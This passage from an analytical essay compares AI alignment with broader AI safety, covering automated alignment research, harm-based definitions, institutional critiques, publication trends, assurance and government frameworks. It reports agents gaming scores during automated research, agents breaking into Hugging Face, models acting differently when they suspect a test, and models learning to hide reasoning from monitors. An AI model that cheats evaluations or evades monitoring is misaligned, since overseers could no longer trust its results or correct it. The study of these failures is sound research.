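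In 2023, the AI researcher Aaron Snoswell pointed out in The Conversation that OpenAI's plan to have AI do alignment research would require OpenAI to align that AI first. Chen and colleagues' work partly addresses this problem, because they also had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, while the version Anthropic released scored 72%. A developer may therefore be able to start with a weaker model that is easier to check.

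The researchers still needed to watch for cheating, which they found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score. A more determined agent could tamper with the scoring, and Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection. Their method also can't address a failure until someone has learned to measure it.

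Choosing what to study is harder to automate. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. Safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all with clearly different scores and judges who were strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

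Even the 60% may be partly luck. Someone guessing at random on 92 pairs would do that well about 4% of the time, and 60% was the highest score among many models. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. But two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, scored near chance on the whole test.

This weakness may be specific to work that is hard to score. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol are among the best models on general tests of agents, and Chen and colleagues' agents did well on failures that a program could measure. No program can score a proposal for reducing the risks of future systems that way. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suggests using automated researchers first for experimental work, including experiments on better ways to check AI research. This plan is sensible, but it depends on the checking methods improving before people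 need to rely on them.

More research also wouldn't solve every problem. The novelist whose book a developer pirated is waiting to be paid. Economists have understood for a century how a charge could solve the problem of the ten firms flooding a permit office, but someone would need the authority to impose it. AI could draft the rule and help enforce it, but some people would lose money and might oppose it. Delegation is therefore a good reason to invest in alignment, but not to postpone data rights or competition rules.

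### Judging every project on its merits

The main alternative is to organise the field around harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that a research project should count as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from developing or deploying AI. Their definition would cover privacy, bias and the use of artists' work without consent, as well as takeover by a hostile system.

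They argue against two narrower ideas of safety. One limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, and the other limits it to the methods of safety engineering. They judge each idea by whether it explains what existing safety research has in common and whether adopting it would reduce harm. Limiting the field to catastrophes fails the first test because most technical safety work studies existing models and applies equally to smaller harms. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb instructions because its training text contained both. Limiting the field to engineering methods would exclude philosophical work on whether an intelligent agent would seek power.

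On the second test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities. The first funds whatever it expects to reduce harm most. The second does the same but considers only catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering, so both will sometimes reject a better project for a worse one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that conferences should cover the whole range of harms, that companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders shouldn't require applicants to mention catastrophe.

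Some readers may worry that catastrophic risks would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it reduced harm most. They suspect it would not, but give no estimate.

The comparison is a little too simple, because a community that always funds the most effective projects will by definition reduce harm most, whereas real funders have to guess which projects those are. In Baig and colleagues' study, safety researchers agreed only about 53% of the time before discussing the proposals, even though all of them were in their own field. Comparing a privacy project with one on deception would probably be even harder. When people can't judge merit reliably, reserving some money for each area protects against a funder's mistakes. A team with a narrow purpose may also achieve more than one that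 reconsiders its subject every year.

These objections apply to abolishing specialities, not to having a broad field that contains them. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that even the broad definition excludes much work on legitimate power and on justice for people AI has already harmed. Harm is therefore a better guide than alignment to the full range of problems, but it misses some wrongs, such as copying a medical file without permission when no one is harmed.

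The dispute has also softened since 2025. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argued that work on existing systems is much easier to study and assess than work on future ones, which used to count against much alignment research. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and researchers can now study models that deceive people or cheat on tasks. A funder who cares only about present harm therefore has reason to pay for some alignment research too.

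### Labour, data and power

Snoswell argues that the alignment frame draws attention away from exploitative labour, misappropriated data, environmental damage and the question of who benefits from AI. He says it also presents AI companies as protecting the public from rogue machines, even though these companies build the machines. And it lets engineers decide which values count, which he thinks should be decided through public debate and democratic institutions. Asking a wider range of users for feedback would not be enough if those users couldn't raise larger questions, such as whether a company should build the system.

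Companies pay people to write and compare answers for alignment training. A model can learn just as well from poorly paid workers as from well-paid ones, so no test of the model would reveal how well they were paid.

Defenders of alignment can reply that other people can still see and address problems that alignment researchers don't study. Labour inspectors, for example, can still visit a data-labelling office. Snoswell also described alignment as mainly about hypothetical future systems, which is no longer true, and allowed that the research might be useful. His objection is therefore strongest where alignment takes money or attention that would otherwise go to these other problems.

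*AI safety on whose terms?* (2023) reported that major AI companies were said to be investing heavily in AI safety while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products. The cuts may have had a separate cause, such as a general effort to save money, but they show that spending more on AI safety doesn't guarantee that a company will protect its present users.

LaCroix keeps the word "alignment" but gives much of the work to institutions. Each of the three sources of misalignment in LaCroix's account calls for different institutions:

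- **Objectives:** regulators, standards and liability rules can limit which objectives companies may use.
- **Information:** audits, incident reports and independent evaluators can show people what a system is doing.
- **Principals:** consultation and public representation can give a say to people whom a system affects but does not serve.

Fixing one source of misalignment may leave the others in place or make them worse. For example, consulting more people makes it harder to write down a single objective. LaCroix predicts that alignment will become more difficult as systems become more general, spread to more settings and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is much easier to align than a general chatbot because its goal is clear and few people disagree about it. The pattern is plausible, though LaCroix does not claim to have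 proved it.

The most important reply is that institutions need technical methods to make their rules effective. A regulator can require honesty, for example, but the rule will achieve little if nobody knows how to train an honest model. LaCroix also classifies a model's failure to learn the intended goal mainly as an information problem. An audit can find a wrong goal but does not correct it, so this classification can make disclosure sound like more of a solution than it is. LaCroix describes governance as complementing technical work, which would make the two positions compatible.

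### Where research effort goes

Safety research seems to be broader than alignment, although critics sometimes write as though alignment had taken it over. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed published research because public discussion increasingly linked AI safety to human extinction, and found a wide range of work on practical problems in existing systems. The review covered 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to 1 November 2023, according to Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, in which Kasirzadeh describes it. Kasirzadeh worries that equating safety with extinction sidelines the engineers who work on these practical problems and makes practical lawmakers suspicious of the whole subject.

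The review predates most research on AI agents. *Whose Safety?* (2026) gives more recent figures, as shares of all safety papers in its sample.

| Type of safety research | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding of models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations (the general theory of goal-directed agents) | 17.6% | 0.6% |

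Most safety papers are now about attacking or constraining models, and the theoretical work closest to the field's original concerns has almost disappeared. The field's choice of topics has therefore already moved a long way towards what critics of the alignment frame recommend. But these categories don't separate alignment from other work, and training for alignment also grew over the period. The number of papers on a topic can also rise while its share falls.

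Privacy gets steady attention, mostly from researchers outside alignment. It accounts for about 22% of papers on AI ethics and almost half of those at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. Work on governance, participation and accountability appears mainly at specialist ethics conferences, where fewer people who build models are likely to see it.

The separation affects methods as well as topics. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares the vocabulary of the two literatures. Working conditions and the environment come up much more often in AI ethics papers, while backdoor attacks and catastrophic risk come up only in safety papers. Machine unlearning also belongs to the safety literature, although it would clearly be useful to a novelist or patient who wants their data removed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposal for shared conferences would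 help, whatever definition of safety the organisers preferred.

Both literatures are small compared with AI research as a whole. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite estimates that from under 1% to 2% of AI publications concern safety. If the share is 2%, moving one in fifty of the remaining papers to safety would roughly double the number of safety papers without taking anything from alignment. Publications are an imperfect measure of effort, since companies keep much of their research private, but these figures suggest that alignment competes for talent mainly with work on making AI more capable. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that alignment papers should routinely assess whether their methods could help someone misuse AI, which would bring misuse into alignment research with little extra work.

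### When people hear "aligned" as "safe"

Even if alignment is a good research priority, the word can mislead people outside the field. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, Krueger warns that the various meanings of "alignment" all tend to make the situation look better than it is. When a researcher calls a model "pretty aligned", meaning that it usually does what users intend, a listener may conclude that it has good values, will keep them as it becomes more capable, or is safe to put in charge of something important. Krueger also objects to talking about "solving" alignment, because current methods are unreliable and nobody knows how aligned a system needs to be.

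The confusion can affect government decisions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the European Parliament, which used Anthropic's models to give people access to its archives, relied on Anthropic's claim that its training method made the models "value-aligned". It also reports that governments took this claim as enough to show legal compliance, although nobody had evaluated the method independently. Even if the claim were true, it would not show compliance, because a model with excellent values could still process personal data unlawfully.

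The claim is also hard to check because researchers often leave "values" undefined. Smart and colleagues read 94 frequently cited papers on value alignment, published between 2016 and 2024, and found that most did not define the term. Many used people's preferences as a substitute. A buyer who is told that a model is value-aligned may therefore know only that people, or another model, rated its answers above others.

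Krueger's most useful distinction is between alignment and assurance, by which he means evidence good enough to justify believing that a system has a claimed property. A developer might align a model perfectly by luck and have no way of knowing it. Assurance may be the harder problem, because developers don't write a model's goals into its code and can't simply read them off after training. Assurance also matters for every other property in dispute. For example, a hospital needs more than the developer's belief that a model protects patients' records; it needs evidence.

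Tests provide weaker assurance if a model recognises them. Suppose a model suspects a test 95% of the time and, in the worst case, always behaves well when it does. Only 50 of 1,000 tests would then show how it normally behaves. Passing 1,000 tests without suspecting any of them would be fairly strong evidence that the model's failure rate is below 0.3%, but passing 50 would only support a limit of about 6%.

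When Anthropic audited Claude Mythos 5.2, it examined the model's internal activity for signs that the model suspected it was being tested. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, or even whether it got better or worse. Without such an estimate, readers can't tell how much to discount a good result.

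Developers can also monitor a model after release, but this has similar limits. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns, based on pre-release tests, that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Großmann cites research in which monitoring became less reliable when agents knew about it. He also cites studies that found that training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning can teach the model to hide what it is doing. It is therefore better for developers to keep some monitors out of training, so that they remain a fair test.

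Outside checks are also rare in the research itself. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a pilot study of ten papers, none of which had independent verification. The papers on attacks and robustness all tested worst cases, but those on training from human feedback and on interpretability did not. One person classified this very small sample, so the figures are only suggestive. Even so, they indicate that alignment researchers could borrow from robustness research the habit of having someone try hard to prove a claim wrong.

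Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end to end view of AI safety* summarises a review of more than 300 sources on AI in engineered systems. The review found no generally shared definition of AI safety and concluded that safe adoption would need new forms of assurance. A funder who gave assurance its own budget would help people working on every property a buyer might ask about, including alignment.

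### How official frameworks divide the ground

Governments have generally not organised their work around alignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment and human autonomy. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models and requires their providers to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

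The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took another approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023. The framework lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability, privacy, and fairness. It divides an organisation's work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk.

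| Framework | What it divides | Where alignment fits |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Risks, mainly by cause | Mostly under malfunctions, which include loss of control |
| EU code of practice | Duties of companies | A possible source of the risks in the safety chapter |
| NIST framework | Desirable characteristics and management tasks | No heading of its own |

Each division highlights different problems. The unlicensed novel clearly belongs under the EU code's copyright chapter, and the patient's record under NIST's privacy heading. The faulty power line counts as a malfunction in the international report and as a reliability failure in NIST's framework. The shops' pricing agents have no obvious place in any of the three and are mainly a matter for competition law. A government that relied on only one of these frameworks would therefore repeat, in a milder form,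 the mistake of relying on alignment alone.

Legislators have a practical reason to use such headings. A court can establish whether a company tested a model, published a summary of its training data or reported an incident, but it would struggle to establish what the model was trying to do. It also can't fine a model for having the wrong aims, so the legal duty has to fall on the company. Legislators can still require companies to look for misalignment, as the EU code in effect does under the heading of loss of control.

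The UK has a specialised alignment programme within an institute that has a wider remit. Smart and colleagues mention the AI Security Institute's £15 million Alignment Project, which funds alignment research. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) shows that the institute also tests whether models can help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, behave autonomously or influence people, and how strong their safeguards are. Privacy and copyright are not on that list, and a data protection regulator and the courts largely handle them.
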